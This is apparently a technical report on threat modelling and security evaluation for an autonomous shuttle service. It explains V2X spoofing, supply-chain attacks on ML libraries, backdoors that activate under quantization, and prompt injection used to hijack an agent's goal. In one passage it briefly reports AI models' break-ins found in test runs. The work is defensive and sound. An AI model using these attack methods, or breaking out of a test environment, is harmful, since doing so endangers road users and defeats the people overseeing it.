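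In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker poses as many vehicles. A shuttle or traffic control centre that trusts a report because five cars confirm it may be trusting one person with five identities. Certificates make this harder, but privacy rules partly weaken that protection. Vehicles sign their messages with pseudonym certificates so that nobody can follow a particular car, and Bannour and colleagues forbid stations to send long-term data that would link one pseudonym to another. If an attacker extracts several valid pseudonyms from one vehicle, honest receivers cannot easily tell that they belong together. Protected key storage, the countermeasure in UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, makes extraction harder.

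An attacker may also get into the vehicle's internal network. The CAN bus, which connects the vehicle's control units, has no authentication or encryption and broadcasts every message to all the units. A compromised unit could report false wheel speeds and so corrupt the dead reckoning that guards against satellite spoofing. It could also flood the bus with high-priority messages and delay a brake command, so that the vehicle brakes late even though the AI decided correctly.

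Adding authentication to the bus does not fully secure it. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues cite a 2017 paper that describes a replay attack against a lightweight authentication protocol for CAN and proposes a three-stage repair. They found little scientific evidence on CAN vulnerabilities after 2017 and suspect this is due to a lack of research more than better security.

### A valid signature on a false position

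A car is parked in a side street, 50 metres from the shuttle. The car's communication unit has valid certificates, but the owner has tampered with the position data that the unit receives. The unit therefore reports that the car is stationary in the shuttle's lane, 50 metres ahead and just around a bend.

The shuttle checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it, that the signature matches, that the timestamp is current and that the message is not a duplicate. Every check succeeds, so the shuttle adds the car to its local dynamic map, which combines sensor data with radio messages. The planner then brakes, although the road is empty.

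Cassou-Mounat and colleagues call this an *illusion attack* and consider it one of the harder attacks to detect, because the message comes from an authorised sender. An attacker can also spoof the satellite signal around an ordinary car, making it sign a false position without its owner's knowledge. Revoking the car's certificate would then punish the owner, who is also a victim.

Bannour and colleagues therefore require stations to check whether the content of each message is plausible:

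- **Position:** whether it is on the road, within range, clear of other vehicles and consistent with the reported speed and heading.
- **Heading:** whether it fits the road and the speed, which rules out a U-turn at 100 km/h.
- **Speed:** whether it is below a set limit and fits the reported acceleration.
- **Signal strength:** whether it fits the sender's claimed position.

They add checks on the vehicle's size and the curvature of its path. But they set no numerical limits and do not specify whether a station should ignore, report or distrust a message that fails a check.

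The checks catch false messages more easily when the reported values are inconsistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses several kinds of false message from VeReMi, a public data set. A car that reports a new random position each time appears to jump across the map at impossible speeds. One that keeps repeating the same position can be caught if it also reports that it is moving. But a car that adds a constant offset to its true position can report its real speed, heading and acceleration, and these will be consistent with the false positions. If the offset runs along a straight road, the false position is on the road too.

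### Measuring how far away the sender is

Signal strength provides evidence from outside the message. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) estimates the sender's distance from the received signal and drops the report if

|d − d̂| > τ · d̂

where *d* is the distance implied by the claimed position, d̂ is the estimate and τ is the tolerance. With an estimate of 50 metres and a tolerance of 30%, the check accepts any claimed distance between 35 and 65 metres. The sender can therefore move its position by up to 15 metres without failing.

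A stricter tolerance would reject more honest messages. If the estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, a 30% tolerance rejects about 1% of truthful reports. Halving the tolerance to 15% halves the room for lying but rejects about 13%. An honest car sending ten messages a second would then have more than one rejected every second. This helps explain why *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* drops suspicious reports without penalising the sender. Penalties were tried and abandoned because noise was damaging honest vehicles' reputations. *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025) describes the same trade-off for convoys of automated vehicles, where the detection threshold must balance missed attacks against false alarms.

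The parked car passes the signal-strength check at any reasonable tolerance because its true and reported positions are both 50 metres from the receiver, in different directions, and a single measurement of signal strength gives no direction. An attacker at another distance could adjust the transmission power. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so a car 100 metres away could appear to be 50 metres away by transmitting at four times the expected power. The check also doesn't work for forwarded reports, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

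The shuttle could also look for the car. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes comparing reported positions with lidar and radar data and escalating the message for further analysis if the sensors detect nothing there. This works well on an open road, but around a bend the sensors would not detect a real car either, so failing to detect one doesn't show that the message is false. The check is therefore weakest where radio messages are most useful, since their main advantage over sensors is that they can report what the vehicle cannot see. In bad weather, the proposed system escalates every message that contains a position, which preserves safety but produces more false alarms.

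A false but consistent message can therefore still stop the shuttle, slow it or send it on a detour. A false message that makes the shuttle go is more dangerous. A car approaching a blind junction could report itself 15 metres further back than it is, and the shuttle might pull out in front of it. The designers could prevent this by letting radio messages make the shuttle more cautious but never less. The shuttle would slow down for a reported car that it could not see, but would not enter the junction just because a message implied that the way was clear. This rule would give up some of the efficiency expected from connected driving, and an attacker could still disrupt the service with false warnings.

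### Software from outside

An attack through a supplier can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a roadside laser affects one shuttle at one place. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that an attacker who already has access to the computers often finds ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems more practical than mathematical attacks on the model.

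In late 2022, the test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index for Python software, and the standard installation tool gave that index priority. The malicious package collected usernames, network addresses, environment variables and files from the machines of developers who installed it. Environment variables often contain access keys, so a similar theft at the shuttle's training site might let the attacker into the update repository.

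Downloaded models can also carry malicious code. Many developers share models in Python's Pickle format, which can run code when someone opens the file. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this, and Smith and Ingram report that such models were still appearing in early 2025. Newer versions of Keras, a machine-learning library, have a safe mode to protect against a similar weakness, but they still load the vulnerable code if the model file comes from an old version.

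A malicious model may behave normally until developers compress it. Vehicle computers often need smaller models, so developers store each parameter as, for example, an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare an object-detection model so that the rounding errors from compression activate a backdoor. An evaluator who tests the full model at the training site would not see the backdoor activate, so the laboratory needs to test the exact version that runs in the shuttle.

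PRISSMA addresses only part of this route. For internet attacks on model updates, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues' threat table refers readers to a chapter on white-box evasion attacks, which doesn't cover malicious packages. Bannour and colleagues require communication stations to verify the signature and version of every software update, which stops outsiders from sending their own updates or reinstalling old ones. But if malicious code enters a library before the developers build and sign the update, every shuttle will accept it because the signature is valid. Smith and Ingram describe errors in the build system of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases in this way.

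They recommend verifying downloads with checksums or signatures, scanning models for backdoors and malicious code, enabling safe loading, and testing models in isolation before use. As with poisoned images, a checksum or signature cannot show that a file was sound when its supplier published it, and a test can miss a backdoor.

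## Choosing which threats the scheme must counter

Evaluators cannot examine every attack on a shuttle service. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues list about 50 assets and seven kinds of threat agent, which gives about 350 pairs of asset and agent, and a pair can involve several attacks. At two days per pair, a laboratory would need 700 working days, or about three years.

Scheme designers usually choose threats by risk, which combines the *impact* of a successful attack with its *feasibility* for a stated attacker. They have to specify the attacker because an annotator can relabel training images during normal work, while a stranger would first have to break into the training site.

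Impact also needs to be defined more broadly than damage to data. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (2024) builds on earlier work that adds business and societal consequences to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, an altered camera image is a loss of integrity whether it hides a litter bin or a child, but the consequences on the road could be far worse if it hides a child.

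### How PRISSMA chose

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues sorted the pairs of asset and threat agent into three groups, based on how the project's partners weighed impact, feasibility and the technical difficulty of the assessment. Laboratories would test the countermeasures to threats that had the highest impact and needed a dedicated method. Auditors would check the countermeasures to serious threats that conventional methods could handle. The partners dropped a threat from the framework if its risk was low, or if evaluating it would cost more than the risk justified.

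The partners used no formula and describe the result as an educated expert estimate. Their table colour-codes each decision but gives no reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the partners thought an attack harmless, impractical or too expensive to check.

In the objectives they wrote afterwards, Bannour and colleagues kept the following threats to components that laboratories can test: replayed messages, jamming, Sybil attacks, blinded or deceived sensors, and evasion of the AI. They left most other threats, including poisoning, extraction and inference, to site security and audits. The earlier table lists threats to ticketing, but the objectives have no separate entry for it, probably because its failure would not cause a collision. The vehicle's internal network appears only as an interface of the communication unit, perhaps because the project took type approval for granted.

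Difficulty of assessment is a sensible basis for choosing between a test and an audit, but a poor reason for dropping a threat, because an attack that is expensive to evaluate is no less dangerous. The out-of-scope group can therefore contain both trivial threats and serious ones that were too expensive to check. A town reading the certificate would need to see the serious ones listed separately as risks it is accepting.

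Rating pairs separately also hides attacks that combine several steps. An attacker who falsifies the shuttle's clock through the satellite signal can then replay an old accident warning, but the two steps are rated under different assets, and each may look manageable by itself.

### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

The car industry's standard, ISO/SAE 21434, handles combinations better because it rates whole attack paths. It defines an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", according to Vicky's Page, a personal website that reproduces the standard's definitions. Falsifying the clock and replaying the warning would count as a single path.

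The standard calls its procedure *threat analysis and risk assessment* (TARA). Analysts identify an asset and the damage that would follow if it lost a property such as integrity. They grade the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They then identify the attack paths that could cause the damage and grade the feasibility of each as very low, low, medium or high. Finally, they combine the impact and feasibility grades into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

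One of the standard's methods grades an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. The example below applies these factors to two threats. In the first, a stranger puts a pattern on a stop sign so that the shuttle fails to stop. In the second, someone corrupts the training images so that the next update makes the fleet ignore people waiting at stops.

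The steps, factors, grades and 1-to-5 scale come from the standard. The points are illustrative, as are the bands, the rule for combining the grades and every judgement about the shuttle. Each factor gets 0 points if it hardly hinders the attacker and up to 3 if it is a major obstacle. A total of 0–3 means high feasibility (grade 4), 4–7 medium (3), 8–11 low (2) and 12–15 very low (1). Impact runs from 1 for negligible to 4 for severe, and

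risk = impact + feasibility − 3, with a minimum of 1.

| | Altered sign, stranger | Poisoned update, annotator | Poisoned update, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the system | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Medium (3) | High (4) | Very low (1) |
| Impact | Severe (4) | Severe (4) | Severe (4) |
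| **Risk** | **4** | **5** | **2** |

The poisoned update gets the highest rating for the annotator and a low one for the outsider, so a single rating for "poisoning" would be wrong for at least one of them.

A countermeasure can lower the risk by reducing an attack's impact or by making the attack harder. If the shuttle's map stores every permanent stop sign, the sticker is as easy to make as before, but the shuttle stops anyway. The impact drops to moderate, and the risk falls from 4 to 2. If a second person must approve each changed label, the annotator needs an accomplice. This raises the score for window of opportunity to 3 and the score for time to 2, which brings the total to 7 and lowers the risk from 5 to 4.

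Threats also affect each other's ratings. A stranger with a stolen copy of the model might score 0 for knowledge and 1 for time, which would bring the sign attack's total to 3 points and raise its risk to 5. A scheme that dropped model theft as a minor threat would therefore have to recalculate the risk of evasion.

The values are less exact than they look. The outsider's 12 points are at the edge of a band, and an expert who awarded 11 would get a risk of 3 instead of 2. The impact scale also stops at "severe", so a sticker at one junction and an update sent to every shuttle get the same grade. A scheme for a whole service should record separately how many vehicles one attack can reach.

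### Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 provides a procedure for analysts to identify threats themselves, while UN Regulation 155, which sets cybersecurity rules for vehicle type approval, lists threats and corresponding mitigations in Annex 5. Upstream, a vendor of vehicle security products, counts 69 threats and vulnerabilities in the annex, in seven groups, with 23 mitigations.

The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation covers passenger cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and quads with automated driving from level 3. The agency says the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. Manufacturers can use the two together. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, another vendor's guide, advises a TARA for each vehicle type that covers the Annex 5 threats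 and is updated as new vulnerabilities emerge.

The list fits the poisoned update fairly well. One entry that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues reproduce describes software manipulated before an update, while the update process remains intact. This happens when developers sign a model trained on corrupted images. The same annex of their paper still contains an unanswered editorial question about whether update procedures were in scope.

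The altered sign does not match any of the reproduced entries well. The closest ones cover interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. The mitigation listed for sensor interference is to apply security controls to systems with remote access, which would not protect against a sticker on a sign. None of the reproduced entries mentions training data or patterns that mislead a model, so a manufacturer could work through them conscientiously without considering evasion.

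Regulators do revise the list of threats. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a supplement, adopted in June 2023, that improved the explanations and examples of spoofing threats. But the regulation still starts from a vehicle type, so it gives little guidance on the training site or the control centre. The *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), by the NIS Cooperation Group of EU member states, the Commission and ENISA, assesses supply chains as well as connected and automated vehicles, which is closer to PRISSMA's perimeter.

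### What the AI catalogues add

Several published catalogues of attacks on AI could fill the gap. MITRE ATLAS lists attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes short lists of the main risks for language-model applications and for agents, and a broader guide, the AI Exchange.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger taxonomy from Cisco, which sells AI security products. It lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. An objective here is what the attacker wants, the reverse of a security objective. For the bookkeeper's agent, the objective could be to hijack the agent's goal, with prompt injection as the technique.

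| Catalogue | What it covers | What it leaves out, according to Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI, with part of the life cycle and supply chain | Harmful content, systems of several agents and tools, attacks that span text, images and sound |
| OWASP lists | Main risks of language-model applications, with part of the life cycle, supply chain and agents | Harmful content, attacks that span text, images and sound |
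| Cisco's taxonomy | All of these areas | Nothing |

Cisco gave itself full marks on all seven dimensions of this comparison, and several of the dimensions are its own design principles. None of them measures whether a catalogue covers radio messages or satellite positioning, which a shuttle depends on. The ratings date from December 2025 and will become outdated as the other catalogues change. The taxonomy is still useful as a checklist for an agent that uses tools and communicates with other agents. It is less useful for deciding which threats to leave out, because Chang and colleagues expect each organisation to set priorities according to its business, sector and appetite for risk.

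There is some evidence that ordinary catalogues are not enough. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) analyses a security monitoring product in which a language model selects responses to alerts. The team applied three established methods: STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types; OWASP's list for web applications; and MITRE's general ATT&CK catalogue. None of them covered unsafe autonomous actions, model drift, escalation of privileged actions or prompt manipulation through the AI component, so the team took these threats from the AI section of a separate framework. However, the paper covers only one product, analysed partly by its own manufacturer, and the team did not try ATLAS or OWASP's AI lists. Model drift is also not necessarily an attack, so a catalogue of attackers' methods could reasonably omit it.

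### Searching a catalogue by asset

Reading hundreds of catalogue entries for each component would be slow. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that searches for threats using a diagram of the system. The user chooses a key asset and a security goal, then draws the architecture from a set of 72 ready-made symbols for AI assets, each with a category such as data, model or actor. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and uses their categories and life-cycle stages to search threat catalogues from ENISA, OWASP and MITRE.

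For the shuttle, a developer would add the store of labelled images to the diagram and mark its integrity as the security goal. The tool could then suggest poisoning as a threat, and the developer would decide whether to add it to the threat model. Countermeasures come from the same catalogues. Von der Assen and colleagues advise users to include data collection in the diagram even when they buy a pre-trained model, because the tool can find threats only to assets shown there. A road sign is not an AI asset, so the developer would have to identify evasion through the model or its input.

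The tool can also estimate losses. Experts give a best and worst case for the cost of an attack and for the number of occurrences, with their confidence in each. The tool draws 100,000 values from the resulting distributions and displays the losses at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, labelled optimistic, expected and pessimistic.

These figures can be misleading for rare attacks. If the experts expect one attack every ten years, the tool's Poisson distribution gives a 90% chance (e⁻⁰·¹) of no attack in a given year. All three losses would then be zero, even if the attack could kill somebody. The tool's loss curve would show the remaining 10%, but a manager who read only the headline figures would conclude that the threat can be ignored. More simulations would not help, because the result depends on the experts' guess of how often the attack will happen.

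### How likely are attacks on AI?

Views differ on how highly a scheme should rank attacks on AI components. Some argue that most of these attacks exist only in laboratories, so they should rank below stolen passwords and unpatched servers. Others argue that a short record without attacks is weak evidence of what a capable attacker will do next.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues offer a scale for grading the evidence. At level I, researchers have attacked a type of algorithm used in vehicles, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At level II, the task is relevant to vehicles, such as traffic-sign classification. Level III requires a demonstration on a vehicle or a similar testbed, and level IV requires a reported vulnerability affecting a vehicle on the road.

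Most of the attacks they selected are at level II, including five of the six entries on poisoning and backdoors. The exception is a lane-detection backdoor on a small testbed vehicle. They rate altered traffic signs at level III. The few entries at level IV are incidents that probably involved no attacker, including a Tesla's crash with a truck. As of 2024, they knew of no poisoning incident and no report of a model stolen from an autonomous vehicle. They add that many AI practitioners see evasion as more of a performance problem than a security problem, and that conventional vulnerabilities seem more common in practice.

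More recent incidents mostly support that ordering. The criminals behind torchtriton and the malicious models on Hugging Face attacked software supply chains, and the interference in Abu Dhabi affected satellite signals. None of these incidents relied on adversarial stickers or poisoned images. ANSSI likewise considers AI-specific attacks less credible for now and finds that existing cyber hygiene practices remain widely effective.

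The levels measure what researchers have published, which depends partly on whether they had a car to experiment with. Wang and colleagues later found attacks that worked every time on some commercial sign-recognition functions, so the evidence for evasion on real vehicles is stronger than the 2024 selection suggests. A low level also does not guarantee advance warning, because a vulnerability can appear at level III or IV without passing through the lower ones, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out.

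A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have occurred when operators can mistake an attack for an ordinary perception error. Even Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by reviewing old test runs.

Even when no attacks have been recorded, the true rate may not be negligible. Suppose autonomous vehicles had accumulated 1,000 vehicle-years without a recorded sticker attack. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 vehicle-years, or one attack every eight years for a fleet of 40 shuttles. If operators recognised only one attack in ten, the limit would rise to more than one a year for the same fleet. The calculation also assumes that attackers will behave as they did before, which may not hold if a fleet becomes a more attractive target or somebody publishes an easy method.

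The TARA avoids part of this problem because it grades how hard an attack is, not how often anyone has tried it. However, it can overrate easy attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out. Incident records are a useful correction when deciding what to test next, but they should not be enough to remove a threat with severe impact.

On that basis, the shuttle's evaluators should start with the update system, supplier software and staff accounts, where attackers have already succeeded elsewhere. They should also test altered signs, because the attack takes few resources and some commercial systems have failed. They should test for backdoors despite the lack of incidents, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend checking every production model for them. Poisoning that only degrades the model can rank lower, because regression tests should catch it.

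## Security objectives and what makes one checkable

Once a scheme's owners have chosen the threats it covers, they have to write a security objective for each one, stating what would count as an adequate response. The laboratory, the auditor and the town buying the shuttle service all work from that objective, and they may interpret it differently if it is vague.

### Objective, policy, requirement and measure

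Policies, requirements and measures are easy to confuse with objectives, and the replayed accident warning helps to separate them.

An objective is an intended result, such as that the shuttle's communication unit shall not act on a replayed message. A policy is a rule that the service must follow, such as Sun and colleagues' example of archiving audit logs every seven days. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems would also count as a policy in a security target. A requirement is a description of what the unit must do, detailed enough for an evaluator to check, such as rejecting any message that is more than two seconds old or that it has already received. A measure is what the engineers build to meet the requirement, such as a table of recent messages in the unit's memory. Two manufacturers can meet the same requirement with different measures.

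The Common Criteria call for objectives in ordinary language, so that a knowledgeable buyer can follow them, and functional requirements in standardised language. Authors take each requirement from a catalogue of templates and fill in the blanks. A template on replay, for example, might have blanks for the types of message and for the unit's reaction. According to the standard, translating objectives into this language forces authors to be precise and lets buyers compare products whose authors describe their threats in different words.

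The current edition lets authors omit the objectives for the target and link threats directly to requirements. This is reasonable for a firewall, whose expected behaviour is well understood. It is riskier for a perception model, because none of the eleven classes of functional requirement that Sun and colleagues list covers whether a learned model's decisions are correct. Authors may write their own requirements, but they first need to decide what those requirements should achieve.

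### Objectives for the target and for its environment

The target cannot counter some threats alone, so the Common Criteria divide security objectives into two kinds. Objectives for the target state what the product itself must achieve, such as keeping the files it exchanges with a server confidential. Objectives for the operational environment state what everybody and everything else must achieve, such as training users or allowing only administrators physical access.

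If the target is the shuttle's communication unit, rejecting replayed messages is an objective for the target. Issuing certificates only to genuine stations is an objective for the environment, because the certificate authorities issue them.

Evaluators test the target against its objectives through the requirements. They do not evaluate the environment, so the standard does not require the environment's objectives to be translated into requirements, and the buyer has to check them another way. For example, the standard includes an objective that administrators shall not behave maliciously, which a buyer might support by adding penalties to the administrators' contracts. The product's guidance must tell the buyer about these objectives, and evaluators check that it does.

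A vendor can therefore make an evaluation easier by moving an objective from the target to the environment. The maker of a roadside unit could promise that the unit resists tampering by someone with a screwdriver, or state that the environment shall keep such people away. The second version needs no test, and a town that does not read the guidance may leave the cabinet unlocked.

Bannour and colleagues make this split only after the objectives are fixed. Their entries for PRISSMA's components leave it out, but the format they adopt for security targets lists the measures that a product needs from its environment.

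Under the Common Criteria's coverage rule, which applies to both kinds of objective, every threat needs an objective and every objective must answer something. Authors must list these links and justify why achieving the linked objectives would counter the threat. The same rule applies between the target's objectives and its requirements.

However, the rule exposes missing objectives but not empty ones. Suppose a security target's only objective were that the shuttle shall resist all attacks. Every threat would trace to it, and the justification would be logically valid, since a shuttle that resists all attacks resists any particular one.

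### PRISSMA's objectives, component by component

Bannour and colleagues say in almost the same words that central stations and developers' premises must each resist "the various existing internet attacks" to protect their numerous assets. Vehicle communication units have ten objectives, including replay protection, plausibility checks on received data, privacy, audit records and secure updates. The vehicle must protect the integrity and availability of sensor data and prevent anyone from replacing a sensor with unauthorised hardware. Satellite positioning has one objective, to ensure the availability and integrity of the service. AI components have the two objectives already mentioned, on the development cycle and on evasion.

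The entry for vehicle communication units is the most detailed, but it fails the coverage rule. Its nine threats include jamming and message congestion, yet none of its ten objectives concerns availability. A unit could meet all ten and still lose communication when jammed. No unit can prevent jamming, but it could detect the loss of contact and tell the vehicle to drive more cautiously, which would limit the harm. The entry also includes secure updating as an objective, although none of the nine threats names a malicious update. Malicious updates are a real attack, so the list of threats should include them.

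The entry for roadside units is less complete. Its first objective breaks off before stating what only authorised users may access. Two others, network segmentation and gateways with strong boundary controls, are measures rather than objectives. An evaluator can check whether a network is segmented, but cannot tell from the entry what the segments are meant to separate.

Bannour and colleagues announce requirements for communication stations, AI components and sensors, but provide them only for the first two. Sensors have only objectives, so an evaluator who wanted to test a lidar would have to invent the requirements.

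### Four questions to ask of an objective

An objective is useful to an evaluator if it is specific, a test could show that the system fails it, somebody inside the perimeter can fulfil it, and achieving it would counter the threat. The table applies these four criteria to nine threats. The results are judgements, and a detailed security target could improve some of them.

| Threat | PRISSMA's objective | Specific? | Can it fail a test? | Can someone inside fulfil it? | Does it cover the threat? |
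|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder takes over remote driving at the control centre | Resist the various existing internet attacks | No | Not fairly, as the attacker has no stated limits | Yes, the operator of the site | In words only |
| Annotator relabels training images | Protect the confidentiality and integrity of the development cycle | Partly | Partly, since an auditor can find a missing control | Yes, except for a bought model | Yes, but not scenes staged for the cameras |
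| Attacker replays an accident warning | Replay protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, the unit's maker | Yes, if the clock is right |
| Recognised station signs a false position | Check received data for plausibility and consistency | Partly | Yes, once somebody sets the limits | Yes, the unit's maker | Only if the false values conflict |
| Attacker jams the vehicle's radio link | None | – | – | – | No |
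| Laser adds a phantom car to the lidar data | Protect the integrity and availability of sensor data | Partly | Only for a stated attacker and equipment | Yes, the vehicle's maker | Yes |
| Attacker sends a false satellite signal | Ensure availability and integrity of the service | No | Not for the satellites | Only for the receiver | Yes, if anyone could achieve it |
| Stranger puts stickers on a stop sign | Resilience to evasion attacks | No | Not as written | Yes, the developers | In words only |
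| Attacker exploits the combination of components | Developers' premises resist internet attacks | No | Not fairly | Yes, the developers | No |

The Common Criteria intend security objectives to be short and fairly abstract. An objective can still be checkable if it leaves the precise details to the requirements. The standard's example about files sent to a server specifies no algorithm or key length, but it does identify the asset, the property and the place where the property must hold. If anybody can read a file in transit, the product has failed. "Resilience to evasion attacks" identifies none of these things, so an evaluator cannot tell from it what would count as a failure.

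### A control centre that must resist everything

Bannour and colleagues knew that their objective for large sites was general. A control centre can face attacks on its websites, computers, networks and staff. They consider it futile to list every attack or countermeasure because there are too many possibilities, the field changes too fast and such sites are not yet standardised. For practical reasons, they rely on established audits under ISO 27001 and ISO 27002.

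Under ISO 27001, an organisation analyses its own risks and sets security objectives. PRISSMA's approach therefore leaves each site to write the objectives that matter. ISO 27002 adds more than a hundred controls, but they have to suit any organisation. One is to set up security perimeters around areas that contain information, which applies to both a control centre and a tax office.

The argument is convincing about attacks, but objectives do not have to list attacks. They can name an outcome that must not occur, whatever route the attacker takes. Bannour and colleagues had already identified the two critical functions of a central station, traffic management and remote control. For remote control, an objective could be:

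*An intruder who controls one office computer in the centre shall not be able to send a driving command to a shuttle.*

Testers could be given an ordinary office computer and ten days to try. If the centre patches its software, the test result may no longer hold, but the objective still applies. The objective also specifies where the attacker starts, which the original does not. Without a specified starting point, a team with enough funding would probably break into any control centre, so no centre could meet the objective.

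An audit would still be necessary, because testers who start from one computer may miss former employees' accounts that still work, which an auditor would look for. A scheme could therefore keep PRISSMA's audits and add a few objectives of this kind for the functions that can move a vehicle.

### Satellites and the whole service

Splitting the objective for satellite positioning would help, because nobody in the shuttle service can ensure that the satellites work. The environment's part would be that the satellite operators provide a usable signal, which the town can only hope for. The vehicle's part would describe what happens when they do not:

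*The shuttle shall detect a false or missing satellite position, and stop relying on it, before its own position estimate is wrong by more than 50 centimetres.*

The vehicle's maker can meet this objective, and a test can show when it has not been met. In the earlier example of a slow attack, the false position drifted by 15 centimetres per second, while the detector tolerated 20. The error would pass 50 centimetres after about 3.3 seconds without an alarm, so that detector would fail the test.

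For the whole ARTS, the only objective is the misplaced sentence about the developers' premises. Bannour and colleagues leave out radio attacks at this level because the entries for vehicles and roadside units include them. That leaves no objective for the combination. A candidate would be:

*An attacker who controls any one component outside the vehicle shall not be able to make a shuttle ignore an obstacle.*

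Testers would receive control of each component in turn, so a system with ten components would need ten tests. Covering every pair would add 45, so a scheme has to specify how many simultaneous break-ins the service should survive.

The developers' premises would probably fail. If one site can both build and sign a model, an intruder there can send the whole fleet a model that ignores pedestrians. The developers could require a second signature from another organisation that retests each model. This would help only if the retests could detect the change, but the developers would at least know about the weakness before the service opened.

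### Turning "resilience to evasion attacks" into a claim

Evasion needs more detail than the other threats because a large enough change can fool any model. A town cannot ask for a shuttle that no alteration would ever deceive. It can ask how much alteration the shuttle withstands, from whom, under which conditions and with what result. For example:

*By day and in dry weather, an attacker who has a copy of the perception model and covers at most a tenth of a stop sign with printed stickers shall not make the shuttle cross the stop line without stopping in more than 1% of approaches.*

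This version gives the attacker access to the model, so the result does not depend on keeping it secret. It also measures the vehicle's movement rather than the label on one image, so stored maps and any other effective safeguard count toward the result.

Testing it against one sticker design is feasible. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 approaches would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 299 approaches can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. At five minutes per approach, the test takes about 25 hours.

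A limit of 1% is too loose for a sign that the shuttle passes all day. Over a day of 60 independent approaches, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 6,000 per approach, and confirming that rate would take roughly 18,000 approaches without a failure. Evaluators could run that many only in simulation. Otherwise, the developers would have to argue from the design, for instance that the shuttle stops at every permanent stop sign on its map whatever the camera detects.

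A second uncertainty is that a cleverer attacker might find a better sticker than the one tested. More approaches cannot reduce it, because they only show how often the tested sticker works. The claim should therefore also state how hard the evaluators searched, such as 20 days' work by a specialist with full access to the model. Bannour and colleagues ask for less, because exploiting an evasion weakness can take a lot of resources. Their evaluator surveys the published attacks and makes a minimal assessment, with the developer's help, of whether they would work.

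### A proof instead of a search

*Certified robustness* means proving that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given image, which removes the need to search for attacks within that limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight guarantee for a method that works with large image classifiers.

*Randomised smoothing* builds a new classifier *g* from an existing one, *f*. To classify an image *x*, the method adds random noise to every pixel, asks *f* for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The answer of *g* is the label that *f* gives most often:

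g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise follows a normal distribution, and σ is its standard deviation on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Suppose *f* gives the top label with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half. Then *g* gives the same label for every altered image x + δ as long as

‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius *R* is about 1.16. The size of the change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

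The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the observed probability. Noisy copies of the image form a cloud around it, and *f* gives the top label to at least 99% of the cloud. An attack moves the centre of the cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the damage is greatest when a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attack moves the centre straight towards it. If 99% of the cloud is on the right side, the centre is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. The attack has to move the centre that whole distance before half of the cloud crosses over and the majority label changes. With any other arrangement of labels, it has to move the centre at least as far.

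The formula can be checked on the linear pedestrian detector from the discussion of evasion. Suppose each of its 10,000 weights has a size of 0.01. The L2 norm of the weights is then 1, and an image with a score of 0.8 is at a distance of 0.8 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the detector finds the pedestrian in Φ(0.8/0.5) = 94.5% of noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which matches the distance. The earlier attack succeeded with a change of 0.01 to every pixel, which has an L2 norm of 1.0 and is therefore outside the radius.

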